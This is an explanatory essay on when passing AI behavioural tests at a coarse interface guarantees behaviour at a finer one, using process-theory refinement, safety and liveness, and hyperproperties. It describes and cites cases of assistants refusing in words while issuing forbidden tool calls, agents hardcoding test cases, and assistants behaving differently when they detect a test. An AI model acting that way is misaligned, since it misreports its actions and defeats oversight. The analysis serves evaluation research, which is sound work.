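# When does passing behavioural tests at one interface guarantee behaviour at a finer one?

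## What is an interface, and what makes one finer than another?

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when no test of a given kind can tell them apart. Computer scientists have studied this relation since the early 1980s, at first for small processes that run side by side and exchange signals. Whether two systems are equivalent depends on which tests are allowed. For example, two vending machines can be equivalent to someone who can only put in coins and wait for a drink, but not to a mechanic who can open the back panel.

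Developers often test a language model on single questions with graded answers, then deploy it in long conversations with memory, live data and tools (programs the model can call, such as a database search or a payment service). Whether good test results establish anything about behaviour in deployment depends on how the two settings relate. Process theory, the branch of computer science that models interacting systems, defines such relations exactly. Its founders had vending machines and communication protocols in mind, so applying the definitions to AI assistants extends their work.

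### States, steps and traces

A labelled transition system is the standard model of something that acts step by step. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $Act$, and a set of steps. Each step is a triple $(s, a, t)$, which means that in state $s$ the system can do $a$ and end up in state $t$. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) compares it to an automaton without fixed initial and final states, though many authors add a start state. Some steps may be silent, and process theorists write τ for their action, which an observer can neither see nor block. A trace is the sequence of visible actions in one run.

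Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds. The action *ask* moves the assistant from its waiting state to a state where it has a request to handle. From there it may *decline* and go back to waiting, or it may first send *refund* to the payment service. So ⟨ask, decline⟩ is one of its traces. If the developers were careless, another is ⟨ask, refund, decline⟩, in which the assistant refunds the customer and then tells them that it can't.

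Whoever defines an interface chooses which actions count as visible. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether AI agents follow procedures, defines a trace as a finite sequence of tool calls, each with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. Such a trace leaves out the message to the customer. For a grader who reads only messages, the refund command is a silent step, and the two runs above look the same.

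### What a system means at an interface

A transition system describes a system without its surroundings. *Contexts, refinement and determinism* (Reeves and Streader, 2010) models the surroundings too. Its model consists of entities (the specifications and implementations that a designer works on), contexts in which an entity can run, and a user, described entirely by the observations available to that user. A context is everything outside the system that interacts with it during a run. For the shop's assistant, that means the customer and whatever its tools connect to. An interface is a set of contexts together with what an observer can record in each.

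Write $O(S,x)$ for the set of records that system $S$ can produce in context $x$. It is a set because the same system in the same context need not do the same thing twice, and a language model that samples its words often won't. The meaning of a system is then everything that an observer could ever write down about it:

$$[\![S]\!] = \{(x,o) : x \in X,\ o \in O(S,x)\}$$

Two systems with the same set of pairs are behaviourally equivalent at that interface, whatever goes on inside them.

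Reeves and Streader call the set of all conceivable pairs the frame, and they distinguish between what a specification forbids and what its frame leaves out. Suppose the frame includes "started but never finished" as a possible record, but no pair in the specification contains it. Then the specification forbids it. If the frame has no such record, the matter stays open, and a later designer may introduce it. Likewise, a shop that specifies its assistant only in terms of messages has not forbidden refund commands, because they are outside the frame. In AI evaluation, *VeriEvolve* (2026), which builds automatic graders for tool-using agents, gives each task a read-only "observation interface" and explicitly covers only tasks whose success is visible through it.

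With meanings defined as sets, refinement is inclusion. System $C$ refines system $A$ when, for every context $x$ of the interface,

$$O(C,x) \subseteq O(A,x)$$

$C$ refines $A$ if every behaviour an observer can see from $C$ is one the observer could also have seen from $A$. Usually $A$ is a specification that leaves some choices open and $C$ is an implementation that fixes them. If this inclusion fails, there is a non-refinement, and an observer can see $C$ do something that $A$ could not have done. If the inclusion holds in both directions, the systems are equivalent.

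In *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, Morgan (2009) describes refinement from a tester's point of view, requiring that the specification can fail any test the implementation fails. Refinement therefore depends on which tests are allowed, and Morgan calls that choice subjective. *Fair Testing*, a paper on process testing, likewise finds no single canonical notion of observable behaviour, and van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I* uses imagined "button pushing experiments" to motivate a hierarchy of equivalences.

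Inclusion ignores frequency, so a record that appears once in a million runs counts as much as one that appears in every run. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter relation for AI systems, under which two systems are equivalent only if they give the same probability to every possible set of evaluation data.

### Watching the ends or the whole run

Reeves and Streader also classify interfaces by when the observer can look. At a transactional interface, the observer can look at most twice, at the start and at the end. The standard example is a program that takes a parameter and returns a value. If it never returns, the observer learns only that. At an interactive interface, the observer can record events throughout the run. In their example, a user inserts a coin into a coffee machine, presses a button, takes a cup of coffee and inserts a second coin, and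 then the machine hangs. Recording only that the machine did not terminate would leave out the coffee the user had already received.

Behaviour can be observed at two interfaces, one between the system and its context and one between the context and the user. Each can be transactional or interactive, which gives four combinations. In three of them, some context passes on everything the user could usefully learn, so one interface is enough to describe the situation. The exception is when the inner interface is interactive and the outer one is transactional, so that the system interacts step by step with its context but the user learns only how the run ended. No choice of context can fix this, because the outer interface cannot convey the intermediate events.

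Two small processes show the loss. Both can complete three steps and succeed, or loop forever after the first step, but only one can also get stuck after the second step. Either process can produce "success" or "no success", so a tester who learns only that result cannot tell them apart. A tester who sees each step as it happens will eventually see a run of exactly two steps, which only one of the processes can produce.

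Much agent testing observes behaviour through a lossy interface. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer who talks to an agent for a shop or an airline, while the agent reads and changes a database through tools. The agent succeeds if the database at the end of the episode matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can get full marks even if it issues a return without the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, because the final database is the same. The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain and several revisions. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, reports that it still contains some invalid tasks.

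### The refund assistant at four interfaces

The shop's assistant can face tests at four interfaces, from a quiz to something close to deployment.

| Interface | Contexts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One question; payment service disconnected | The final text, which a grader marks |
| 1 | A whole conversation, in which the customer reacts to earlier answers; payment service disconnected | All messages, in order |
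| 2 | As at 1, with the tools either live or disconnected | All messages and tool calls, in order, with the results of the calls |
| 3 | A series of sessions, with memory that lasts from one to the next or starts out empty | As at 2 for every session, plus what the assistant stores |

The first three correspond to ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, separates single-turn evaluations (a prompt, a response and some grading logic) from multi-turn ones. It also separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In one of the guide's worked examples, a refund, the graders check that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less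 and sent a confirmation.

Suppose two assistants, P and Q, answer every refund request with "I cannot refund this" and behave identically on all other messages. The only difference is that Q also sends the refund command just before it writes the refusal. At interface 0 they have the same records in every context, so they are equivalent there, and both get a perfect score on a test of refund policy. They are also equivalent at interface 1, since a longer conversation only produces more of the same sentences. They are not equivalent at interface 2, where P's record of a refund request is ⟨"I cannot refund this"⟩ and Q's is ⟨refund, "I cannot refund this"⟩.

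Other faults show up at other interfaces. An assistant that writes "Very well, I have refunded it" when a customer asks for the third time matches P at interface 0 but differs from it at interface 1. If an assistant remembers a customer's claim to have a manager's standing approval and acts on it only in a later session, detecting the fault requires interface 3.

Real models sometimes behave like Q. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models access to tools and harmful requests in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then scored the text and the tool calls of each run separately. In one run, a model wrote that it "must follow data protection protocols" while calling tools to query clinical data and export a document, both with forbidden parameters. All six models produced runs in which the model declined in its final text but still made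 the calls. Even when the models were instructed to verify authorisation before any call, 219 such cases remained. The text was scored by matching phrases, and the tools were mock-ups, so these are counts of attempts, but an attempt is enough for the comparison with Q. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same pattern with a search tool, where the model declines in words after it has already issued the call.

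### Embeddings

Interface 2 seems plainly finer than interface 0, and an embedding makes that exact. Let $X_c$ and $X_f$ be the contexts of a coarse and a fine interface, and $O_c$ and $O_f$ their observations. An embedding is a pair of maps. The first, $e$, takes each coarse context to a fine context. The second, $r$, takes each fine record to a coarse record. Together they must satisfy, for every system $S$ and every coarse context $x$,

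$$O_c(S,x) = \{\, r(o) : o \in O_f(S, e(x)) \,\}$$

So anyone with access to the fine interface can carry out a coarse test by setting up $e(x)$, running the system, and applying $r$ to the result. The fine interface is strictly finer if no embedding exists in the opposite direction.

From interface 0 to interface 2, $e$ turns a question into a conversation containing only that question, with the payment service disconnected. The map $r$ deletes the tool calls and keeps the last message, so it sends P's record and Q's record to the same text, as it should. There is no embedding from interface 2 to interface 0. P and Q have identical records at interface 0 in every context, so any map applied to those records gives the same result for both, but the results would have to differ to match their records at interface 2. Embeddings can also be composed. A session at interface 2 becomes a series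 of one session with empty memory at interface 3, so interface 0 embeds in interface 3 too.

The embedding works only if the payment service can be disconnected at interface 2. If a real service always answered the assistant's calls, the assistant might well write something different, and then no context at interface 2 would reproduce the quiz. A product that always runs with live tools is therefore not automatically "finer" than the test bench, even if it looks richer.

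Reeves and Streader use a different definition. In their simplest case, the coarse frame is a subset of the fine one. A translation they call embedding carries a coarse specification to the fine level by allowing everything outside the coarse frame. Projection translates a fine specification back to the coarse level by discarding every pair outside the coarse frame. In general, they require a Galois connection, which consists of two translations between the levels such that a refinement on either side corresponds to a refinement on the other.

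The definition with $e$ and $r$ is not in their paper, and it differs from the subset case in a way that matters for Q. Projection drops any run that contains the refund command, because the coarse frame has no such runs, whereas $r$ keeps the run and removes only the command. A grader who reads only text also sees the run without the command.

### Three ways to become finer

The simplest way to make an interface finer is to record more. The contexts stay the same, and $r$ discards the additional detail. Cartagena and Teixeira make this kind of comparison by scoring both the text and the tool calls of the same run. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) gives an example from programming. One agent fixes a bug by hardcoding the cases that the unit tests check, another fixes it by repairing the algorithm, and both pass all the tests. Recording the code as well as the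 test results distinguishes them.

An interface can also be made finer by allowing more contexts while the observer's powers stay the same. Morgan gives a minimal example with two variables, $v$, which the observer sees, and $h$, which the observer does not. One program sets $h$ to 0, and the other sets it to either 0 or 1. Neither changes $v$, so the observer cannot tell them apart. If each program runs inside a larger one that then copies $h$ into $v$, the observer still sees only $v$ but can now distinguish them, because only the second program ever shows a 1.

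For AI systems, the obvious new context is one with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools enabled. Of the requests that Qwen3-14B declined in chat, 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run, compared with 10% for Command R 7B. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom calls tools. It did so on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The two settings do not form a clean embedding, because the prompts with tools also name the tools to use, so wording and context change together.

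Reeves and Streader distinguish two reasons an action can be missing from a coarse interface: it happens but isn't observed, or every coarse context blocks it. The first applies to Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, where the forbidden call was visible in the log. The second applies to the plain chats of Gupta and colleagues, where the model had no tool to call, so even a perfect record would have shown no tool call.

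The remaining way to make an interface finer is to split one coarse action into several. Reeves and Streader's *Flexible refinement* (2007) treats this, known as action refinement, as a special case of moving between levels. In their 2010 paper, they replace a single event, a robot pressing a vending machine button, with an attempt to press followed by either an acceptance or a rejection. Only accepted presses are visible at the coarse level, where rejected attempts become silent steps.

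"Issue a refund" can also be split into checking the customer's identity, sending the command and sending a confirmation. The definition of $r$ must then specify how to classify an incomplete sequence. If $r$ maps every sequence containing the command to "refund issued", the coarse record will not show whether the identity check took place.

### A finer interface is not a refined system

The terms "refinement" and "finer" are easy to confuse. Refinement relates two systems at one interface, while "finer" relates two interfaces, whatever the system. Reeves and Streader use "refinement" for both, calling the first horizontal refinement and the second vertical refinement. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theory of what evaluators can certify about AI systems, also uses "refines" for observers. Each observer divides the possible inputs into cells of inputs that it cannot tell apart,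 and one observer's division refines another's when each of its cells lies inside one of the other's. The first observer then has the finer interface, in the terms used for the shop's assistant.

Suppose the shop starts with an assistant that always writes "I cannot refund this" but sends the refund command on only some runs. At interface 2, both P and Q refine this assistant, since each does only things the original could have done. Replacing the original with P refines the system without changing the interface. If the shop instead keeps the original and starts logging tool calls, the interface becomes finer, because the shop can now see more of what the same assistant does.

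The interface also determines whether a system can be refined further. Reeves and Streader call a system deterministic within a frame when each context yields exactly one record. On refund requests, the erratic assistant is deterministic at interface 0, where it can give only one sentence, but non-deterministic at interface 2. A developer working at interface 0 would consider that part of the design finished. They would also find that Q refines P, which is true at interface 0 but false at interface 2.

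### Interfaces that have no order

Many pairs of interfaces have no embedding in either direction. Mahran expects nested observers to be the exception, and gives a small example of two that aren't nested. There are twenty worked solutions, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the answer sorts them into ten groups of two, while a judge who reads only the reasoning sorts them into two groups of ten. Each judge separates solutions that the other groups together, and together they can tell all twenty apart.

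In process theory, too, two experimenters can each do something the other can't. Bisping's thesis chapter *Context: The Spectrum of Equivalences* compares one who can copy a running system and explore several continuations with one who follows a single run and then sees which actions are impossible at its end. This can happen even within one benchmark. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sees both sides of the conversation but none of the tool calls, while the grader uses the final database and only the agent's side of the conversation.

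Results can differ a great deal between unordered interfaces, where neither is finer than the other. *LiveCraft* (2026) tests agents over long tasks in a real-time open world and varies what they observe and how they act. With text observations and keyboard-and-mouse control, GLM-5.3-flash had the best mean score of four models, 45.1, and GPT-6-astra had the worst, 27.7. With the same text observations but ready-made action tools, GLM-5.3-flash came last with 45.2, while GPT-6-astra rose to 75.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 81.0. Neither control scheme is a cut-down version of the other, so there is no reason to treat either ranking as a finer measurement than the other. A developer API and a chatbot website for the same model may also be unordered.

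When neither of two interfaces is finer than the other, an evaluator can always pool them by allowing the contexts of both and keeping the records of both. The pooled interface is at least as fine as each of them, but it may not be as fine as the one customers will use.

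## Which conclusions survive the move to a finer interface?

Suppose the shop's tests at interface 0 have shown it every text the assistant can write in reply to every single question. No real testing gets that far, and whether a finite number of tests can ever be enough is a separate question. The assumption is still useful because, if the shop then draws a false conclusion about what the assistant does with live tools, we know that more testing at interface 0 would not have helped.

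### The transfer criterion

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the admissible class, the set of systems that the shop assumes its assistant belongs to. Let $T$ be the set of systems that pass the coarse test, and $\Phi$ the set of systems that have some property at the finer interface, such as never sending a refund command. Passing guarantees the property if and only if

$$\mathcal{A} \cap T \subseteq \Phi$$

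In words, no admissible system may both pass the test and lack the property.

To prove the criterion, suppose first that no admissible system passes the tests but lacks the property. Then any admissible assistant that passes must have the property. If there is such a system, the shop's assistant might be that system, because passing does not rule that out. The criterion is not a quoted theorem, but it fits a reading of refinement in *A robust semantics hides fewer errors* (Reeves and Streader, 2009), where a specification stands for the set of all implementations that satisfy it. A test result likewise stands for the set of systems that could have produced it.

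Whether a system passes can depend only on its coarse records, so two systems that are equivalent at the coarse interface pass together or fail together. It follows that there is a most lenient pass mark that still guarantees $\Phi$:

$$T^{*} = \{\, S \in \mathcal{A} : \text{every } S' \in \mathcal{A} \text{ with } [\![S']\!]_c = [\![S]\!]_c \text{ is in } \Phi \,\}$$

If a test passes an admissible system outside $T^{*}$, it also passes a coarse twin of that system that lacks the property. P and Q are such twins, since they differ only in Q's refund command. P is harmless, but it lies outside $T^{*}$ as long as Q is admissible. In that case, no test that grades only texts can pass P and also guarantee that no refund commands go out.

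### Three routes to a guarantee

The easiest way to meet the criterion is to ask only about properties that the coarse records already settle. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, work out which properties these are in the case of compilers. A compiler translates a program from a source language into a lower-level target language, and the translated program may produce events that the source language cannot express. Abate and colleagues link the traces of the two levels by a relation and derive from it two translations of properties. For an embedding, which links each fine record $o$ to the coarse record $r(o)$, the translations are

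$$\tau(\pi_c) = \{\, o : r(o) \in \pi_c \,\}, \qquad \sigma(\pi_f) = \{\, c : \text{every } o \text{ with } r(o) = c \text{ is in } \pi_f \,\}$$

$\tau$ maps a coarse property $\pi_c$ to the strongest fine property it guarantees, and $\sigma$ maps a fine property $\pi_f$ to the weakest coarse property that guarantees it. Applying these maps to one AI system at two interfaces, rather than to a program and its translation, is new. The underlying theorem requires only that every fine record be linked to some coarse record that can occur, and an embedding ensures this in the contexts that $e$ produces.

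For the property "the final message contains no card number", $\sigma$ returns the set of texts without card numbers, so interface 0 is enough to decide whether the property holds in one-question conversations with the payment service disconnected. For "no refund command", $\sigma$ returns the empty set, because any text could be left after $r$ deletes a refund command from a record. Abate and colleagues also get the empty set for the property "never runs out of memory" with the verified compiler CakeML. A compiled program can run out of memory but a source program cannot, so reasoning about source traces cannot prove that the compiled program never will.

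The shop could instead argue that Q is not admissible. Suppose its engineers put a program in front of the payment service. The program holds each refund command until the assistant has replied to the customer, and forwards it only if the reply announces a refund. Suppose also that the assistant writes the same texts whether or not the service is connected. Then no admissible system can write "I cannot refund this" and still issue a refund, so the text test is enough.

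Compilers are a real example of this route. Machine code can write to the hard drive, but the source language in one of the examples from Abate and colleagues cannot. With the kind of compiler they describe, the compiled program can write to the drive only if the source program has undefined behaviour, a fault after which the language allows anything to happen. Proving that the source has no such fault therefore proves that the compiled program never writes to the drive. This conclusion covers an event that appears in no source trace, and it holds because the compiler limits which machine programs can arise. Evidence for a narrow class has to come from this kind of knowledge about how the system is built, because P and Q agree on every text, so no collection of texts can be a reason to exclude Q and keep P.

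The remaining option is to raise the pass mark. Suppose a third assistant, H, answers every refund request with "A colleague will reply to you" and sends no commands, and that no admissible system both writes that sentence and sends commands. If the test requires the sentence, H passes, P and Q both fail, and the guarantee holds. However, P fails even though it did nothing wrong. This option also depends on the admissible class. If the class includes everything an engineer could build, then some system in it writes the same texts as H but also sends commands, and the same is true for every other pattern of texts. $T^{*}$ is then empty, so no system can meet a pass mark that guarantees the property.

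### Why failures carry over and passes do not

The equation that defines an embedding, $O_c(S,x) = \{\, r(o) : o \in O_f(S, e(x)) \,\}$, consists of two inclusions that support different conclusions. The left-to-right inclusion means that every coarse record comes from some fine record, so violations carry over to the finer interface. If the shop sees the assistant reveal a card number at interface 0, there is a context at interface 2 in which the assistant produces a record containing the same message. Demonstrated abilities carry over too. An assistant that has written a working program in reply to a single question can also write it at interface 2.

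Read from right to left, the equation means that applying $r$ to any fine record in the context $e(x)$ would give a record that appears at the coarse interface. So if the coarse records are clean, the fine records in those contexts are clean in every respect that $r$ keeps. We can't conclude anything about what $r$ deletes, including Q's refund command, or about contexts that $e$ never produces. The assistant that gives in when a customer asks for the third time passes at interface 0 because no context there contains three requests.

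A conclusion that a system is unable to do something may also fail to hold at a finer interface. An assistant that fails to multiply two long numbers in a single reply may manage it with a calculator, and an assistant whose payment service is disconnected will look unable to issue refunds. A claim that the system can do something in at least one context carries over from the coarse interface to the finer one, but a claim that there is no context in which it can do something carries over only from the finer interface to the coarse one.

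A passed coarse test still shows, at the finer interface, that the system has an ability in the context $e(x)$, but customers may never create that context. For example, an assistant that answers a question correctly with its tools disconnected might answer it wrongly when a search tool returns a misleading page. The coarse result shows that the system can give the correct answer, but not how often it will do so in use.

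Without an embedding, an evaluator can't assume either inclusion in the equation. Suppose a test bench uses a mock payment service that sometimes returns error messages the real service never sends. If the assistant misbehaves after one of those messages, the fault may have no counterpart in deployment. Abilities can also fail to carry over. In LiveCraft, GPT-6-astra did far better with ready-made action tools than with keyboard-and-mouse control. An evaluator who can establish only one of the inclusions can still draw the conclusions that depend on it. For instance, if every record from the test bench can also arise in deployment, then any violation found on the bench can too, even though deployment may produce other records in the same context.

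### Abstractions in model checking

Model checking, the automatic verification of a mathematical model of a system, appears to have the opposite rule. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) studies abstractions, simplified models that merge many states of a system into one and keep every step between them. If every run of the abstraction satisfies a requirement, every run of the system does too. But if a run of the abstraction violates the requirement, the system may still satisfy it.

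Coarse models and coarse tests err in opposite directions. Merging a model's states removes no runs and usually adds some, because the simplified model may enter a merged state through one of its original states and leave it through another. A clean result therefore covers every real run, but a violation may be in one of the added runs. A coarse test observes the real system in fewer contexts and in less detail, so the behaviour it shows is real, but it may miss a lot.

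The rule for abstractions also depends on the kind of requirement. Piribauer and Zschuppe use computation tree logic, a language for statements about a system's branching futures, such as "on every path, this always holds" or "on some path, this eventually happens". In general, only statements built from the "every path" kind carry over from an abstraction to the system. Their counterexample for "some path" statements is a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. A rough abstraction of the counter has a path that reaches zero after exactly three steps, but a more detailed abstraction has no such path, because the rough one merged too many values.

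The same result holds for a looser relation called simulation. One model simulates another if their states can be paired so that each starting state of the simulated model has a partner, partners agree on the facts of interest, and the simulating model can match every step of the other with a step to a partner state. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) restates the known result that any "every path" statement true of the simulating model is also true of the simulated one.

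This could help with an AI assistant, although the theorem was developed for other systems. Nobody can write out a large language model as a manageable transition system, but an engineer can model it as a component that might send any message or command at any moment. The engineer then needs an exact description only of the ordinary program between the language model and the payment service. If every path of the resulting system model has an identity check before any refund, the same is true of the real assistant, whether its language model resembles P or Q. The engineer cannot conclude in the same way that an entitled customer can get a refund, because that is a "some path" statement and the real language model may never take the path.

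### Safety and the system that does nothing

"No refund without an identity check" is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some bad thing from ever happening. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set $P$ of infinite executions, and let an execution that stops repeat its last state forever. $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside it has a beginning $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can repair:

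$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

So a violation always happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. For example, sending a refund before checking the customer's identity is a violation, even if the check happens afterwards.

Van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, shows that a new system inherits every safety property of an old one exactly when all the new system's traces are also traces of the old system. If the old system has no bad traces and the new system adds no traces, the new system has no bad ones either. For the converse, call a trace "bad" if the old system does not have it. The old system then has no bad traces, so a new system that inherits all the old system's safety properties has none either, which means it adds no traces.

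If a shop updates its assistant and the new version adds no traces at interface 2, this theorem guarantees that every safety property of messages and tool calls survives the update. If the shop has compared only texts, it guarantees this only for safety properties of texts. For example, Q can write only texts that P could also write, so replacing P with Q preserves every safety property of texts.

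Trace inclusion also doesn't require a system to do anything. The University of Oxford's *CSP Refinement*, part of the manual for an automatic refinement checker, describes a process, STOP, that never performs any event. STOP refines every process under trace inclusion and satisfies every safety specification. Likewise, an assistant that returned an empty reply to every prompt and never called a tool would pass any test that only counts harmful outputs.

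In *Introducing extra operations in refinement*, Boiten separates the two demands that a customer makes of a replacement system. Consistency, the only one that trace inclusion checks, requires that the old system could have done whatever the new one does. Enabledness requires that operations available in the old system remain available in the new one.

The enabledness condition also comes in different strengths. A weak version, which Boiten describes in the Event-B method, requires only that the new system not get completely stuck where the old one could continue. If the original assistant offers a customer a refund form and a complaint form, the new one could drop the refund form as long as it kept the complaint form. The stronger version checks each operation separately, so it would not allow this.

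Process theorists often protect availability by recording refusal sets as well as traces. A refusal set is a set of offered actions that a system will not take in its current state, and a failure is a trace paired with a refusal set. Under failures refinement, the new system may block only what the old one might have blocked after the same trace. STOP therefore no longer refines every system, since it blocks every action from the start.

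### Liveness

Enabledness ensures that a customer can ask for a refund, but not that an answer ever arrives. A requirement that something good eventually happens is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider define it by the condition that every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

Their examples include termination and guaranteed service, in which every request eventually receives a response.

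They also prove that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property $P$, adding every execution whose beginnings can all be continued into $P$ gives a safety property. The set of all executions except the ones just added is a liveness property, because every beginning has a continuation in that set. If a beginning can be continued into $P$, that continuation is in the set, and if it can't, none of its continuations were added, so they are all in the set. The two sets have exactly $P$ in common. In the shop's requirement that "every request gets an answer, and no refund precedes its identity check", the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property.

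By definition, any finite record can still be extended to one that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite record can show that the property has failed. If a customer has waited an hour for an answer, the answer may still come. The tester can see some failures if the interface records that a system has stopped for good, but a system that is merely slow never produces that record. The practical solution is to set a deadline, which requires the interface to record time. "Answers within a minute" is a safety property, because an answer that comes after a minute of silence cannot undo the violation.

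Trace inclusion does not preserve liveness, as STOP shows. Van Glabbeek proves that any refinement relation that preserves liveness in every context must compare the systems' failures, infinite traces and divergences. A divergence is a point after which a system can keep working internally forever without doing anything visible.

Even this relation can equate processes that differ in a way that matters in practice. In van Glabbeek's example, two processes may both idle forever, so neither guarantees that any action will happen. If they proceed, both perform an undesirable action $c$, but only one follows it with a useful action $g$. They have the same liveness properties, but only the process that performs $g$ satisfies what van Glabbeek calls conditional liveness, the requirement that if $c$ happens, $g$ eventually follows. "If the assistant charges the customer, it eventually places the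 order" has this form. An agent satisfies this requirement if it stalls before charging the customer, but not if it stalls after the charge and before placing the order.

Murray, in *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP*, finds that some useful liveness requirements cannot be written as refinement checks in any of the standard models that checking tools can handle. These include liveness under fairness assumptions, such as the assumption that a system does not ignore one waiting customer forever while serving others. Every safety requirement, by contrast, survives refinement and can be written as a refinement check against a fixed specification.

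### The refinement paradox

Safety and liveness are judged one run at a time, but confidentiality depends on how runs compare with one another, so refinement can destroy it even when every run is acceptable on its own.

Let the context contain a secret bit $h$ that the observer cannot see. The specification $A$ may output either bit, whatever the value of $h$. The implementation $C$ outputs $h$.

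| Secret bit | Possible outputs of $A$ | Possible outputs of $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In each row, $C$ refines $A$ because $A$ can do everything $C$ can. An observer learns nothing about the secret from seeing $A$ output 1, but an observer who knows how $C$ works and sees it output 1 learns that the secret is 1. No single run of $C$ shows this leak, because "the secret is 1 and the output is 1" is also a run of $A$.

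An AI assistant could reveal hidden information without sending any unusual message. Suppose a shop allows its assistant to open with either "Hello" or "Good day", and the assistant's hidden instructions mark some customers as suspected fraudsters. If the assistant says "Good day" only to those customers, a grader who reads one transcript at a time will approve every transcript, but a customer who knows the pattern can tell from the greeting whether the shop suspects them.

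Morgan repairs the refinement order by adding to each outcome, alongside the visible and hidden values, the set of hidden values that an attacker must still consider possible. The attacker may know the program's source code and follow its steps, but cannot see the hidden variable. A secure refinement may enlarge the set of possibilities but not shrink it. In the example, $A$ always leaves the attacker with $\{0,1\}$, whereas $C$ leaves either $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, so $C$ does not securely refine $A$.

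### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of the system's traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of them.

Refinement removes traces, so it preserves a hyperproperty exactly when removing traces from a system that satisfies the hyperproperty always leaves a system that satisfies it. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two traces that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same. It is subset-closed because removing traces cannot create a new pair that violates this requirement. Generalized noninterference is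 not subset-closed, because it requires that for any two traces there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other, and refinement may remove that third trace.

Several common requirements for AI systems also involve comparing runs. Classifying them as hyperproperties applies the theory to a new subject.

| Requirement | Runs to compare | What should match |
|---|---|---|
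| Consistency | The same question in two wordings | The answer |
| Equal treatment | The same refund request under two customer names | The decision |
| Acting the same when tested | The same request with and without signs of a test | Messages and tool calls |

No single transcript can violate any of these. Declining a refund may be proper under the shop's policy, and the unfairness shows only when that transcript is compared with another in which a customer with a different name received the refund.

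A match can be defined strictly or loosely. The strict definition requires any two comparable runs to lead to the same decision. Two finite runs can refute it, so it is what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety hyperproperty, and it survives refinement. But it also rules out an assistant that decides borderline cases at random, even if it treats all names alike. The looser definition requires only that the set of possible decisions be the same for both names. It permits randomness but does not survive refinement, because the refinement paradox applies with the customer's name as the secret bit. If the original assistant may either grant or decline a request under either name, a refined version may grant it for one name and decline it for the other.

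An assistant can fail to act the same when tested and when not tested in the same way. Suppose a specification lets the assistant either ask for confirmation before a small refund or send it directly. An implementation could ask only when it detects a test, and the specification would still allow every run.

An evaluator must be able to collect several runs to check a requirement of this kind. In Clarkson and Schneider's account, the observer can reset and restart the system at any time. AI developers can usually do this by opening a new session with empty memory, but a customer whose assistant remembers earlier conversations may not be able to. Clarkson and Schneider show that, for strict comparisons, the evaluator can treat two copies of the system running side by side as a single system, so that a disagreement between the copies becomes an ordinary safety violation. *Verifying Hyperproperties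 with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends this method, known as self-composition, to a larger class of hyperproperties.

Refuting a requirement can take more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and can output a share in a run. It may take $k$ runs to refute the requirement that the system never reveal all $k$ shares across its runs. No finite set of runs can refute a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since enough quick responses later could always bring the mean down. Similarly, a fixed set of transcripts cannot refute a requirement that two groups of customers receive refunds at the same overall rate, because later decisions can even out any difference seen so far. Evaluators can still estimate such rates statistically.

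As with single runs, a difference found by a strict comparison remains at a finer interface, but a match may not. If two coarse records show different decisions, the fine records behind them must differ too, because $r$ maps each fine record to only one coarse record. Matching coarse records may still come from different fine ones. Abate and colleagues describe a case where the source interface shows only inputs and outputs, while the target interface also shows running time. A source program whose public outputs do not depend on its secrets may compile to one whose running time does. The compiler then guarantees confidentiality only against observers who cannot measure time. Similarly, an assistant could write the same reply to two customers but search only one customer's files, and comparing the replies would show no difference.

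Suppose we require an assistant to act the same whether or not there are signs of a test. Checking this means comparing a run with such signs to a run without them. If every context at the coarse interface contains signs of a test, only the first kind of run can occur there, so no number of records from that interface can show that the assistant violates the requirement.

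## What can a stronger observer see that a weaker one misses?

A shop that logs every message and tool call knows what its assistant did, but not what else the assistant could have done at each point. A tester with more control can find out, for example by blocking an action to see whether the assistant picks another, or by restarting it several times from the same saved state. These experiments can distinguish two systems that produce identical logs.

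In *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, van Glabbeek imagines each system as a sealed machine and gives the tester more and more controls. He counts fifteen equivalences, even among systems with no silent steps and finitely many options in each state.

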